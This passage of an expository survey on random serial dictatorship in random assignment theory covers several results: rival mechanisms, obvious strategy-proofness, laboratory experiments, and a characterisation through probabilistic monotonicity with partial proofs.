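|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 50 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,002 | 7 | 4 |

### Four agents and three objects

With a third object, agents have six possible rankings instead of two, and strategy-proofness connects more profiles. There is still room for a rival to RSD. We can construct one by starting from RSD and changing it only when the reports fit this pattern:

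- Agent 1 ranks a, b, c.
- Agent 2 ranks a, c, b.
- Agent 3 ranks b above c, with a in any position.
- Agent 4 ranks c above b, with a in any position.

RSD gives each order of choice probability 1/24. The altered mechanism changes the probabilities of four orders:

| Order | New probability | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0 | b | a | c | nothing |
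| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0 | a | c | nothing | b |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/12 | a | c | b | nothing |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1/12 | b | a | nothing | c |

In all four orders, agents 1 and 2 choose first and leave either b or c. In these orders, RSD is as likely to offer b to agent 4 as to agent 3, but the altered mechanism always offers the last object to whichever of them ranks it higher. Agent 3 gets b instead of c with probability 1/24, and agent 4 gets c instead of b with the same probability. Agents 1 and 2 have the same chance of getting each object as under RSD.

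The altered mechanism is ex post efficient because it only draws orders of choice. It is strategy-proof for agents 1 and 2 because their lotteries are always the same as under RSD. For agent 3, the change depends only on how she ranks b against c, and it can only move probability towards the one she ranks higher. The same is true of agent 4, so neither has a reason to lie.

Assigning the roles at random restores equal treatment. If agent 3 ranks b, a, c and agent 4 ranks c, a, b, the reports fit the pattern in only one of the 24 ways to assign roles. Agent 3's chance of b is then 1/576 higher than under RSD.

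Ben Zaquen and Holzman use a different construction when there are more agents than objects and at least three objects. An agent who would choose first gives another agent a small chance of her favourite object in return for her second choice, but only if the other agent also prefers the first of these objects to the second. As they define it, the mechanism is not strategy-proof, because the first agent can sometimes avoid the trade by changing which object she ranks second. The mechanism above does not have this problem, so their classification still holds for four agents and three objects.

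### The proof for four agents and four objects

With four agents, adding a fourth object makes RSD the only rule that satisfies the three axioms. Ben Zaquen and Holzman prove this by induction on the number of disagreements in a profile. Two agents disagree about a pair of objects if they rank the two in opposite orders, and the count covers all six pairs of agents and all six pairs of objects. In the base case there are no disagreements, so all the rankings are the same and each agent gets each object with probability 1/4.

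For any other profile, suppose the axioms already determine the matrix at every profile with fewer disagreements. We look for an agent who ranks x directly above y while at most one other agent agrees with her. If she swaps x and y, she agrees with at least two others, so the number of disagreements falls and, by assumption, we know her lottery after the swap. The swap doesn't change her chances of getting the other two objects, so we only need to find how her remaining probability is split between x and y before the swap.

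One easy way to do this is to find a second pair of neighbouring objects with the same property, which gives her chance of x or y directly. The other is to use efficiency, if she can never get one of the two objects.

For example, suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 rank a, b, c, d and agent 4 ranks b, a, d, c. We can find agent 4's probabilities of getting c and d by swapping b and a in her ranking, and her probabilities of getting a and b by swapping d and c. The other three agents have the same ranking, so they share the remaining probability of each object equally.

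If this method determines the lotteries of three agents, the fourth agent's follows because each object's probabilities sum to 1. The method also suffices if the agents whose lotteries are still unknown all have the same ranking. Ben Zaquen and Holzman check the remaining profiles one by one in an appendix.

One such profile is the four-object version of the smallest counterexample. Agents 1 and 4 rank a, b, c, d, and agents 2 and 3 rank b, a, c, d. Each agent shares her preference between a and b with just one other agent, and she can receive either object, so neither method works. The earlier proof that ordinal efficiency is impossible set the probability of getting one's second choice at this profile to zero. If we call this probability x instead, the same steps determine its value.

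Let agent 4 swap b and c, so that she ranks a, c, b, d. Everyone's chance of c is now as follows:

- *Agent 4* cannot get b, because whoever had c would want to swap with her. Before her own swap, she had probability x of b and 1/4 of c, so she now gets c with probability 1/4 + x.
- *Agents 2 and 3* get c with probability 5/24 each, as in the earlier proof.
- *Agent 1* gets c with the remaining probability, 1/3 − x.

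If agent 1 swaps a and b in her ranking, she has the same ranking as agents 2 and 3, and each of the three gets c with probability 1/4. Her swap cannot affect her chance of c, so 1/3 − x = 1/4 and x = 1/12, as under RSD.

The market with two objects has no c to connect these profiles, so x can take other values. The calculation never moves d from the bottom of a ranking, so it also works with three objects if d stands for receiving nothing. The rival mechanism for three objects must therefore differ from RSD at other profiles.

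As with three agents, the proof uses only the equations in the swap conditions, not the inequality. It also needs only support efficiency and the condition that every agent receives an object and every object is used. Any mechanism that satisfies these weaker conditions and equal treatment must be RSD, even though the weaker conditions alone do not guarantee ex post efficiency.

Suppose there are at least four agents and at least as many agents as objects. A similar induction shows that the axioms determine the matrix at any preference profile where, for every pair of objects, at most one agent disagrees with the rest about which is better. A rival can therefore differ from RSD only at profiles where, for some pair of objects, at least two agents prefer the first and at least two prefer the second.

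### How the other markets get their rivals

For four agents and at least five objects, Ben Zaquen and Holzman remove agent 5 from the five-agent counterexample. Nobody then has to give up b for c, so the organiser can assign b more often and leave c unassigned more often.

They also have a general method for turning a rival in a small market into one in a larger market, by adding equal numbers of agents and objects. The added agents choose first, in a fixed order. If they take exactly the added objects, the original agents use the rival mechanism for the remaining objects, and otherwise they use RSD. The organiser assigns agents to these roles at random.

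The original agents still have no reason to lie, because they cannot influence what the added agents choose. Neither do the added agents, because each takes their favourite remaining object. If the original agents always used RSD, drawing the roles at random would make the whole mechanism RSD. Using the rival in some cases therefore produces a rival in the larger market, provided the changes from RSD do not cancel out. They cannot cancel out if the original rival dominates RSD, since every change then makes some agents better off and none worse off.

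Starting from two objects, this method covers every market with at least four agents and at least two more agents than objects. Starting from the mechanism for four agents and three objects, it covers markets with exactly one more agent than objects. It cannot produce a rival for five agents and five objects from the market with four of each, because the smaller market has no rival.

These constructions work because the axioms leave slack, for which Ben Zaquen and Holzman give two reasons. First, an inequality in the swap conditions may hold strictly under RSD, so a small change does not violate it. In the market with four agents and two objects, moving a to the top raises agent 1's chance of a from 1/6 to 5/12 under RSD, but strategy-proofness requires only that this chance not fall. Second, an agent's swap may leave some probabilities unrestricted. Strategy-proofness limits how a report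 affects the lottery of the agent who submits it, but does not directly limit its effect on the other agents' lotteries.

### Adding more axioms

The second kind of slack might be removed by adding axioms that limit how one agent's report affects the others. Bounded invariance is one such axiom, but Ben Zaquen and Holzman show that adding it does not make RSD unique in markets with at least six objects and at most one fewer agent than objects, even if the mechanism must also be anonymous and neutral.

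Their construction for six agents and six objects shows how this works. Agents 1 to 4 all rank a first and b second, and their third choices are c, d, e and f respectively. Suppose agent 5 ranks c, d, e and f in that order, with a and b anywhere. Agent 6 can have any ranking. Starting from RSD, the organiser moves a small probability from the first two of these orders to the last two:

| Order | Change | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
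|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 5, 6 | Less likely | c | d | b | a | e | f |
| 2, 1, 5, 3, 4, 6 | Less likely | b | a | e | f | c | d |
| 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, 6 | More likely | b | d | e | a | c | f |
| 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 6 | More likely | c | a | b | f | d | e |

Agents 1 to 4 keep their chances of every object. Agent 5 gets d instead of e slightly more often, and agent 6 gets e instead of d more often by the same amount. If agent 5 ranks c, d, e and f differently, agents 1 to 4 change places in the table to match, and she still gives up some chance of her third choice among the four for an equal chance of her second. The inequality in the swap conditions permits this exchange at every report she can make.

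Bounded invariance holds because the exchange never affects anyone's chance of a or b. Agents 1 to 4 can stop the exchange by changing one of their top three choices, but only a and b can rank above that change. Agent 5's report can change which objects the exchange involves, but when she swaps two neighbouring objects, the exchange changes nobody's chance of an object she ranks above them. Drawing the names of the agents and objects at random makes the mechanism anonymous and neutral, and it still differs from RSD.

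Ben Zaquen and Holzman then add two more axioms, both of which RSD satisfies. The first extends non-bossiness to random mechanisms. If an agent changes her report and her own lottery stays the same, every other agent's lottery must stay the same too. In symbols, for every profile P, agent i and alternative report P′<sub>i</sub>,

$$f(P)_i=f(P'_i,P_{-i})_i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(P)=f(P'_i,P_{-i}),$$

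where P<sub>−i</sub> stands for the other agents' reports.

The mechanism for six objects already satisfies this axiom if the exchange is small enough. Whenever an agent can affect the exchange by swapping two neighbouring objects in her ranking, the swap also changes what she gets in at least one order of choice, so her lottery under RSD changes by at least 1/n!. An exchange smaller than half of that cannot cancel the change, so her lottery under the mechanism also changes.

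The second axiom, cross monotonicity, requires that when an agent moves an object up one place in their ranking, no other agent's chance of receiving that object rises. Ben Zaquen and Holzman found a similar condition in work on cost sharing, but knew of no earlier use of cross monotonicity in assignment problems.

RSD satisfies cross monotonicity because serial dictatorship does so for every order of the agents. Suppose agent 2 gets x after agent 1 has moved x up. If agent 2 chooses before agent 1, agent 2 would also have got x under agent 1's old report. If agent 2 chooses after agent 1, then agent 1 must have chosen something she ranks above x. Agent 1 would have made the same choice under her old report, so agent 2 would still have got x.

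To satisfy this axiom as well, the exchange has to involve different objects. Among those other than a and b, it has to use the third and fourth choices of agent 5's counterpart instead of her second and third. The construction then works with at least eight objects and at most one fewer agent than objects. In markets of that size, RSD is not the only mechanism that is ex post efficient, strategy-proof, anonymous, neutral, boundedly invariant, non-bossy and cross monotonic.

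Bade's theorem covers every deterministic mechanism that is efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy, but requiring a random mechanism to be non-bossy is not enough to make it RSD. The result for bounded invariance covers only markets with six or more objects, so it does not settle whether that axiom makes RSD unique with five agents and five objects.

### When another mechanism dominates RSD

Some of these alternatives also dominate RSD. With four agents and two objects, the alternative gives every agent a better lottery than RSD does when two agents prefer one object and two prefer the other, and the same lottery as RSD otherwise.

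For any larger number of agents and two objects, the best choice is

$$\varphi(R)=\min\left\{\frac2n,\frac1{|R|}\right\}.$$

This gives each agent the highest chance of getting her favourite that the axioms allow. The agents outside R also benefit from a higher φ(R), because they then get *b* more often and *a* less often.

The gain does not disappear as the number of agents grows. Suppose half the agents prefer object a and half prefer object b. Under RSD, the first two agents to choose have the same favourite about half the time, and one of them has to take the other object. So each object goes to an agent who prefers the other about a quarter of the time. Under the best mechanism, this never happens at such a profile.

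Ben Zaquen and Holzman use their method of adding agents and objects to show that RSD is dominated whenever there are at least two objects and at least two more agents than objects. They leave open the case of exactly one more agent than object. The mechanism above shows that RSD is also dominated with four agents and three objects, because agents 3 and 4 gain and nobody loses. Adding agents and objects extends this result to every larger market with one more agent than object.

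RSD is also dominated if there are at least four agents and more objects than agents. In the market with four agents and five objects, agent 1 gains from the exchange without taking anything from the others. The same method extends the result to larger markets.

These results are consistent with *On constrained efficiency of strategy proof random assignment*, which shows that no strategy-proof and boundedly invariant mechanism dominates RSD. That theorem assumes that each agent receives one object, so it does not apply when agents outnumber objects.

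With only two objects, bounded invariance also has no effect. It restricts what can happen when an agent changes her ranking below some object, but with two objects, any change affects her first choice. The mechanism that dominates RSD for four agents and two objects therefore satisfies it. The mechanism for four agents and three objects also satisfies it. That mechanism differs from RSD only in the probabilities of b and c. With three objects, an agent can change her ranking below b or c only by keeping that object first and swapping the other two, and this swap never affects whether the mechanism departs from RSD.

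The theorem can also fail when there are more objects than agents. If we remove agent 6 from the mechanism for six objects, agent 5 still gets d instead of e slightly more often, but nobody has to give up d. The mechanism remains strategy-proof and boundedly invariant, and dominates RSD. The theorem must therefore require a balanced market, where every agent receives an object and no object is left over. With six agents and six objects, agent 5 can get d more often only if agent 6 gets it less often, and agent 6 may prefer d to e.

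## Obvious strategy-proofness: a characterisation for balanced markets of any size

The rivals to RSD are all strategy-proof, but an agent may find it hard to see that telling the truth is best for her. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) proposed a stricter condition that depends on how the agents play the mechanism. In balanced markets of any size, RSD is the only efficient and symmetric mechanism that satisfies this condition.

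### Obviously dominant strategies

Li treats a mechanism as a game played over time, in which a strategy specifies what an agent does whenever it is her turn. A strategy is obviously dominant if, compared with any other strategy, its worst possible outcome from the point where the two first differ is at least as good for the agent as the other's best possible outcome. The worst and best cases range over everything she does not know at that point, including the other agents' choices and any random draws. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every agent has an obviously dominant strategy, whatever her ranking.

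RSD passes this test if the agents choose in turn. When her turn comes, an agent sees the remaining objects and takes one. If she takes her favourite, she gets it for certain, and any other choice gets her something she likes less.

RSD is not obviously strategy-proof if the agents submit rankings. In the example from the first section, agents 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c, and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. If agent 3 tells the truth and comes last in the order, she gets c. If she reports a, b, c and comes second, a has already gone, so she gets b, her favourite. The best outcome from lying is therefore better than the worst outcome from telling the truth.

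These two outcomes come from different orders. In any given order, agent 3 does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying. But to see this, the agent has to go through the possible cases one by one, which economists call contingent reasoning.

Li proved that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that an agent can recognise as dominant without contingent reasoning. An agent who cannot reason contingently knows which outcomes can follow each of her choices, but not which circumstances lead to which outcome. If three agents submit rankings of three objects, each of the six possible rankings can lead to any of the objects, so she has no grounds for preferring one ranking to another. If she instead picks an object from those on offer, each choice leads to only one outcome.

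A second theorem, by Li, states that an organiser can run a mechanism using only promises that each agent can check for herself if and only if some obviously strategy-proof game produces the same outcomes. For example, an agent who picks an object can see whether she gets it, but if she instead submits a ranking and gets her third choice, she cannot tell from this whether her first two choices had really been taken, so she has to trust the organiser.

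Obvious strategy-proofness also protects against some joint manipulation. If a group abandons its obviously dominant strategies, its members cannot all get better objects in the same random draw, because the first member to deviate cannot gain. RSD played in turns has this property even though it is not group-strategy-proof. In the earlier examples of joint manipulation, the members gain on average across orders, but not in every order.

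Top trading cycles is not obviously strategy-proof when there are at least three agents with fixed endowments, however the organiser arranges the game. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own a, b and c, and everyone ranks her own object last. Some agent must be the first to reveal which of the other two objects she prefers. Say it is agent 1, and she prefers b to c. If she tells the truth, agents 2 and 3 may trade with each other and leave her with a. If she claims to prefer c, she gets it if agent 3 wants a, and she prefers c to a. The same argument applies to agents 2 and 3, so whoever goes first has no obviously dominant strategy.

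If the organiser draws the endowments at random, however, there is an obviously strategy-proof game with the same lottery, namely RSD played in turns.

### Do people make fewer mistakes when they choose in turn?

Li compared the two formats in an experiment with 144 students at Ohio State University, who played in fixed groups of four. In each round, a group shared out four money prizes worth between $0 and $1.25. Everyone could see the values, so the correct ranking was clear. Participants received priority scores from 1 to 10, and those with higher scores went first. Half the groups submitted rankings and half chose in turn, for ten rounds each.

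Li also ran a single round with 404 other participants and prizes of up to $15. The table shows how often the final assignment differed from the one that dominant strategies would have produced:

| | Submitted rankings | Choosing in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Rounds 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| Single round with larger prizes | 40% | 8% |

In the ten-round experiment, 29% of the submitted rankings contained errors. The most common error was swapping the two best prizes. This affects the outcome only if both prizes are still available, in which case the participant gets the second-best prize instead of the best. In the single round, participants who submitted an incorrect ranking lost $2.30 on average. Li reports that Luyao Zhang and Dan Levin found a similar error rate of 37% in another experiment with submitted rankings.

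When participants choose in turn instead of submitting a ranking, they pick one object at a time, and each pick is final. Bó and Hakimov separated these two differences in *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020) by adding a format in which picks are tentative. If the mechanism rejects a participant's pick, she chooses again from a smaller menu. This format is not obviously strategy-proof, because a pick does not guarantee the object.

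*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Linchen Zhang, 2026) reports that participants in serial dictatorship played truthfully 72% of the time when they submitted rankings, 75% when they made tentative picks and 98% when they made final picks in turn. The difference between 72% and 75% was not statistically significant, so most of the gain in truthful play came from making the picks final. But participants received significantly better objects with tentative picks than with submitted rankings, and final picks brought no further improvement. Most of the mistakes with tentative picks may therefore have been harmless.

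Zhang offers another explanation for Li's results. Choosing between a and b from a menu is in effect comparing two rankings that differ only in the order of a and b. The menu draws a participant's attention to the comparison that matters, whereas asking her for a whole ranking does not.

Some evidence from auctions supports this. People bid closer to their true values when they drop out as a price rises than when they submit sealed bids, and only the rising-price auction is obviously strategy-proof. But about half the difference disappears if people submit sealed bids and then watch a rising price determine the winner. Letting them bid as the price rises, which makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, removes only another 12% of the difference, and this effect is not statistically significant. Zhang acknowledges that watching the price may also teach people from experience.

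The evidence that people make fewer costly mistakes when they choose in turn is therefore stronger than the evidence that obvious strategy-proofness is the reason.

### The theorem of Pycia and Troyan

Pycia and Troyan proved that, among obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, RSD and those equivalent to it are the only ones that are both Pareto efficient and symmetric. Starting in 2016, they circulated the result in drafts of *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, but removed it when the journal *Econometrica* asked them to shorten the paper. *Econometrica* published the theorem separately in September 2026.

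The theorem applies to balanced markets of any size in which agents rank the objects without ties and everyone receives one object. Its terms have the following meanings:

- A *mechanism* is a game played over time, together with a strategy for each agent and each ranking she might have. It may include random draws.
- It is *Pareto efficient* if every assignment it can produce is efficient at the agents' true rankings.
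- It is *symmetric* if exchanging two agents' rankings, and also exchanging the objects they receive, leaves the lottery over whole assignments unchanged.
- Two mechanisms are *equivalent* if they give every whole assignment the same probability at every preference profile. This is stronger than welfare equivalence.

The theorem is consistent with the counterexample of Basteck and Ehlers, but it implies that no obviously strategy-proof game can produce the lotteries of their mechanism.

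### Reducing the problem to deterministic games

Bade's theorem left two obstacles to proving that RSD is unique. A strategy-proof mechanism need not be a lottery over deterministic strategy-proof mechanisms, and even if it is, some of those deterministic mechanisms may be bossy. Obvious strategy-proofness removes the first obstacle.

An obviously dominant strategy remains obviously dominant when agents learn more about earlier moves, because with fewer possibilities left, the worst outcome from following it cannot get worse and the best outcome from deviating cannot get better. The organiser can therefore make all random draws at the start and let everyone see the results and all later moves. After the draws, the agents play a deterministic game that is still obviously strategy-proof and efficient.

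The coin toss from the section on trading cannot be reduced to deterministic games in this way. It is strategy-proof but not obviously strategy-proof, because agent 1 may get her second choice if she tells the truth and may get her favourite if she lies.

Since symmetrisation leaves a symmetric mechanism unchanged, the mechanism is a lottery over symmetrisations of deterministic games. If each of these symmetrisations is equivalent to RSD, so is the mechanism. It remains to prove this equivalence for the symmetrisation of every efficient and obviously strategy-proof deterministic game, including the bossy ones that Bade's theorem does not cover.

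### Taking an object or passing

Pycia and Troyan showed that every obviously strategy-proof mechanism in this setting is equivalent to what they call a millipede game. Whenever an agent moves, she can take one of the objects offered to her and leave, and sometimes she can pass and wait for something better.

Passing must be safe, which means that if an agent can no longer get an object the game has never offered her, then on her next turn she must be able to take anything it offered her before. Her obviously dominant strategy is to take the best object she can still get if it is on offer, and otherwise to pass.

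Efficiency restricts these games further. The proof builds on work by Bade and Yannai Gonczarowski, who call an agent a lurker if she has been offered every object she could get except one and is waiting for that one. Different lurkers wait for different objects, and at any time at most two non-lurkers who have already had a turn can still be in the game.

When another agent takes an object that no lurker is waiting for, each lurker gets the object she has been waiting for. If the agent instead takes an object that a lurker is waiting for, all lurkers who began waiting before her still get theirs. The displaced lurker takes her favourite of the remaining objects, which may displace a later lurker. The agents who are left then play a smaller game of the same kind.

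### The three-agent game

Pycia and Troyan illustrate the proof with a game for three objects (a, b and c) and three roles (I, II and III).

1. Role I can take a, take b or pass. If role I takes an object, role II chooses one of the other two and role III gets the last.
2. If role I passes, role II can take b or pass. If role II takes b, role I gets c and role III gets a.
3. If role II also passes, role III can take any object. If role III takes a or b, role I gets c and role II gets the other. If role III takes c, role I chooses between a and b, and role II gets what is left.

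Passing is safe for an agent in role I whose favourite is c. She either gets c or, if role III takes it, can still choose between a and b. After role I has passed, role II can end up only with a or b, so an agent in this role takes b if she prefers it to a and otherwise passes, which gets her b at worst.

The game favours some roles over others, so the organiser draws at random which agent plays which role. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c and agent 3 ranks them c, b, a. For each of the six draws, there is a different order of choice that leads to the same assignment under serial dictatorship:

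| Agents in roles I, II, III | Moves | Objects for agents 1, 2, 3 | Matching order of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 takes a, 2 takes b | a, b, c | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 takes a, 3 takes c | a, b, c | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 takes a, 1 takes b | b, a, c | 2, 1, 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 takes a, 3 takes c | b, a, c | 2, 3, 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 passes, 1 passes, 2 takes a | b, a, c | 3, 2, 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 passes, 2 passes, 1 takes a | a, b, c | 3, 1, 2 |

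Each of the two assignments therefore has probability 1/2, as under RSD.

The last two rows show why the general proof is difficult. In the fifth row, the agents move in the order 3, 1, 2, but the matching order of choice is 3, 2, 1. Agent 3 is first in the order of choice even though the other two agents learn what they will get before she does.

### Matching roles to orders in larger games

Like the earlier equivalence theorems, the proof matches role assignments one to one with orders of choice, separately at each preference profile.

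To build the match, Pycia and Troyan follow the game until an agent takes an object. The agents who receive objects that lurkers were waiting for come first, in the order in which the waiting for each object began, regardless of who was waiting. The agent who receives an object that nobody was waiting for comes next. The same procedure then orders the agents in the rest of the game.

This can leave two agents tied. Serial dictatorship gives the same assignment whichever of them goes first, but breaking ties carelessly could match two role assignments to the same order. The last part of the proof shows that the ties can always be broken so that each order occurs exactly once.

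The theorem has two consequences. The first is that an organiser who wants efficiency and symmetry gives up no possible outcomes by insisting on strong obvious strategy-proofness, a stricter condition that makes games even easier to play. In the three-agent game, an agent in role I who passes has to trust herself to choose well later. Suppose she prefers c to a and a to b. If she passes, loses c to role III and then mistakenly takes b, she would have done better to take a at the start. The stricter condition rules out this risk, and RSD satisfies it because each agent chooses only once.

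The second consequence covers mechanisms that are not symmetric. Suppose that swapping rankings between agents does not change a profile's probability. Then every efficient and obviously strategy-proof mechanism gives, on average, the same share of agents their first choice as RSD does. The same is true of the share who get one of their top two choices, and of other statistics that don't depend on the agents' names. For example, a serial dictatorship in a fixed order is unfair to the agents who choose last, but on average it gives as many agents their first choice as RSD does.

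### Why equal treatment of equals is not enough

The theorem fails if equal treatment of equals replaces symmetry. Pycia and Troyan cite a class of counterexamples from their 2023 paper that are efficient, treat equals equally and satisfy even strong obvious strategy-proofness.

A mechanism for four agents shows how this can happen. The organiser draws two agents at random to choose first, also in random order. Each takes an object and hands in her full ranking. The organiser then decides which of the other two agents chooses next:

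- If the two rankings differ, the organiser tosses a coin.
- If the rankings are the same, there is no coin toss. The remaining agent with the lower number goes next if the lower-numbered agent of the first pair also went first. Otherwise, the one with the higher number goes next.

Each agent gets the object she picks, and the only other agents her ranking affects are those who choose after her, so the mechanism is obviously strategy-proof. It is efficient because the agents always choose one after another.

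The mechanism also treats equals equally. If the first two agents have the same ranking, they take the same two objects between them whichever goes first. The other two agents then face the same remaining objects, and each is equally likely to choose next. Each of the four agents has the same chance of getting each object as under RSD.

But the lottery over whole assignments differs from RSD's. Suppose everyone ranks the objects a, b, c, d. The mechanism gives these objects to agents 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order, with probability 1/12, and it gives the assignment in which agents 3 and 4 swap objects probability zero. RSD gives each assignment probability 1/24. Because agents 3 and 4 have the same ranking, symmetry requires the two assignments to be equally likely, so the mechanism violates it.

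This example is welfare-equivalent to RSD, and the theorem implies that the same is true of any efficient and obviously strategy-proof mechanism whose assignment matrices are anonymous. Drawing the roles at random makes such a mechanism fully symmetric without changing its matrices, so by the theorem they are the matrices of RSD. If the mechanism only treats equals equally, drawing the roles at random still produces RSD but may change the matrices. The theorem therefore does not settle whether the original mechanism is welfare-equivalent to RSD in markets with five or more agents.

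### When organisers collect rankings in advance

Basteck objects that RSD is no longer obviously strategy-proof when organisers collect rankings before the draw, as many do, including the Amsterdam school boards. Many participants therefore never benefit from the property that the theorem uses to single out RSD.

Pycia and Troyan reply that the property matters even to organisers who cannot let people choose in turn, because it lets them explain the mechanism simply. Organisers can tell applicants that the computer will go through their lists one by one and take the best remaining object on each, just as the applicants would if they were present.

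The experiments give this reply only limited support. In the version with submitted rankings, Li's participants had printed instructions, which the experimenter read aloud, but more than a third of the games still ended with the wrong assignment. The instructions deliberately did not say which strategy was best, so an organiser who explains why ranking truthfully is best might get better results.

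Zhang describes an experiment by Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas that tested explanations of this kind in other mechanisms. They told participants in a sealed-bid auction that the other bids set a price, and that their own bid decided only whether they bought at that price. The explanation did not lead more participants to bid truthfully, although a similar one helped in a voting experiment.

An organiser with a few dozen rooms can avoid the problem by calling people in one at a time. Li's groups of four took about 40 seconds per round when they chose in turn, less than the 90 seconds allowed for submitting rankings. With thousands of school applicants, waiting for each family to choose could take weeks, so the organiser may have to rely on submitted rankings and a good explanation.

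## Probabilistic monotonicity: a characterisation through whole assignments

Obvious strategy-proofness singles out RSD only if the agents choose in turn. Basteck characterises RSD, for any numbers of agents and objects, with an axiom that RSD also satisfies when the organiser collects rankings in advance. The axiom, probabilistic monotonicity, concerns the probability of each complete assignment. If the agents' rankings change so that every agent ranks the object she receives in a given assignment at least as high as before, that assignment must not become less likely.

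### What the axiom requires

Let μ be an assignment, μ<sub>i</sub> the object it gives to agent i, and f<sub>μ</sub>(P) the probability that the mechanism selects μ at profile P. Write x P<sub>i</sub> y if agent i ranks x above y. The axiom requires that

$$f_\mu(P')\ge f_\mu(P)\quad\text{whenever}\quad \{x: x\,P'_i\,\mu_i\}\subseteq\{x: x\,P_i\,\mu_i\}\ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

The condition on the right means that no object ranked below μ<sub>i</sub> has moved above it. It is not enough for μ<sub>i</sub> to keep the same rank. If an agent who gets b changes her ranking from a, b, c to c, b, a, then b is still second, but c has moved above it, so the axiom does not apply.

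Take the example from the first section, where agents 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. Suppose agent 2 then swaps b and c. RSD gives these probabilities:

| Objects of agents 1, 2, 3 | Agent 2 reports a, b, c | Agent 2 reports a, c, b |
|---|---|---|
| a, c, b | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| c, a, b | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| b, a, c | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| a, b, c | 1/6 | 0 |

In the first row, agent 2 gets c, which has moved up, so the probability may rise but not fall. In the next two rows she gets a, which is at the top of both rankings, so the axiom applies in both directions and these probabilities cannot change. In the last row she gets b, which has moved down, so the probability may fall.

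RSD satisfies the axiom because every serial dictatorship does. Suppose some order of choice produces μ, and the agents' rankings then change without any object moving above the one an agent receives in μ in that agent's ranking. The first agent still takes the same object, so the second agent has the same objects to choose from and makes the same choice as before, and so on down the order. Every order that produced μ therefore still does. For deterministic mechanisms, the axiom is the same as Maskin monotonicity, which appeared in the proof of Svensson's theorem.

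### Four equivalent conditions

Basteck states the other two axioms for whole assignments as well. Only efficient assignments may have positive probability, and equal treatment is the stronger condition from the first section, on swapping objects between agents with the same ranking. For a mechanism that satisfies both axioms, the theorem says that the following conditions are equivalent:

1. The mechanism satisfies probabilistic monotonicity.
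2. It is strategy-proof and *weakly object-wise non-bossy*. The second property means that if an agent swaps two neighbouring objects in her ranking and her chance of some object z stays the same, every assignment in which she gets z keeps its probability.
3. It is *pairwise responsive*. If an agent swaps two neighbouring objects x and y, every assignment in which she gets neither of them keeps its probability.
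4. It is RSD, in the sense that every complete assignment has the same probability as under RSD.

The first condition implies the second. When an agent moves y from just below x to just above it, monotonicity keeps the probability of every assignment that gives her neither object unchanged, and no assignment that gives her y becomes less likely. Adding up these probabilities gives the swap conditions for strategy-proofness. If her total chance of y also stays the same, each assignment that gives her y must keep its probability, since none can become less likely. The same reasoning applies to x.

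The second condition implies the third because, when she swaps x and y, strategy-proofness leaves her chance of each other object unchanged. Weak object-wise non-bossiness then implies that the same holds for the probability of every assignment in which she gets one of those other objects. With five agents and five objects, for example, an agent gets z in 24 assignments. When she swaps two other objects, strategy-proofness guarantees only that the sum of these 24 probabilities stays the same, whereas pairwise responsiveness guarantees that each of them does.

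Pairwise responsiveness alone does not imply strategy-proofness. A mechanism that gives each agent in turn her least preferred remaining object is pairwise responsive, but agents would do better by reversing their rankings. This mechanism is inefficient, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The restriction to neighbouring objects in the second condition is necessary, because RSD can violate the corresponding property for larger changes. Suppose there are five agents. Agents 2 and 3 rank the objects a, c, d, b, e, and agents 4 and 5 rank them b, c, d, a, e. Agent 1 ranks either a or b first and e second. Either way, she gets e with probability 2/3, because she gets her favourite only if she chooses before the two other agents who rank it first. But the assignment that gives e, a, c, b and d to agents 1 to 5, respectively, has probability 11/120 if her favourite is a and 9/120 if it is b.

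### The proof for a balanced market

The second profile in the table shows how the axioms determine probabilities. Agent 1 ranks the objects a, b, c, agent 2 ranks them a, c, b, and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. No two agents have the same ranking, so equal treatment imposes no restriction.

One assignment gives b, a and c to agents 1, 2 and 3. Agent 2 has a, so she can swap c and b in her ranking without changing this assignment's probability. Agent 3 has c, so she can then swap b and a in hers, again without changing the probability. Everyone now ranks the objects a, b, c, and equal treatment gives each of the six assignments probability 1/6. This assignment therefore had probability 1/6 before the swaps.

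For the assignment c, a, b, agent 2's swap alone leads to the first profile in the table, where agents 1 and 2 have the same ranking. By the argument just given, the two assignments that give c to agent 3 each have probability 1/6 there. The remaining 2/3 is split equally between a, c, b and c, a, b by equal treatment, so each has probability 1/3. Therefore c, a, b also has probability 1/3 at the original profile, which leaves 1/2 for a, c, b.

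The general proof is by contradiction. It assumes that a mechanism f is efficient, treats equals equally and is pairwise responsive, but is not RSD. Then, at some profile, f and RSD give some assignment μ different probabilities, which is called a discrepancy. Both mechanisms give inefficient assignments probability zero, so μ is efficient and some order of choice produces it. Let i be the last agent in that order and z her object.

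Every other agent chose while z was still available, so each prefers her own object to z. Each can therefore move z to the bottom of her ranking through swaps that don't involve her own object. By pairwise responsiveness, these swaps don't change the probability of μ under f or RSD, so the discrepancy remains.

If there is a discrepancy at any profile where everyone except i ranks z last, and i gets something she prefers to z in it, she can move z to the bottom as well and the discrepancy remains. All the agents then rank z last.

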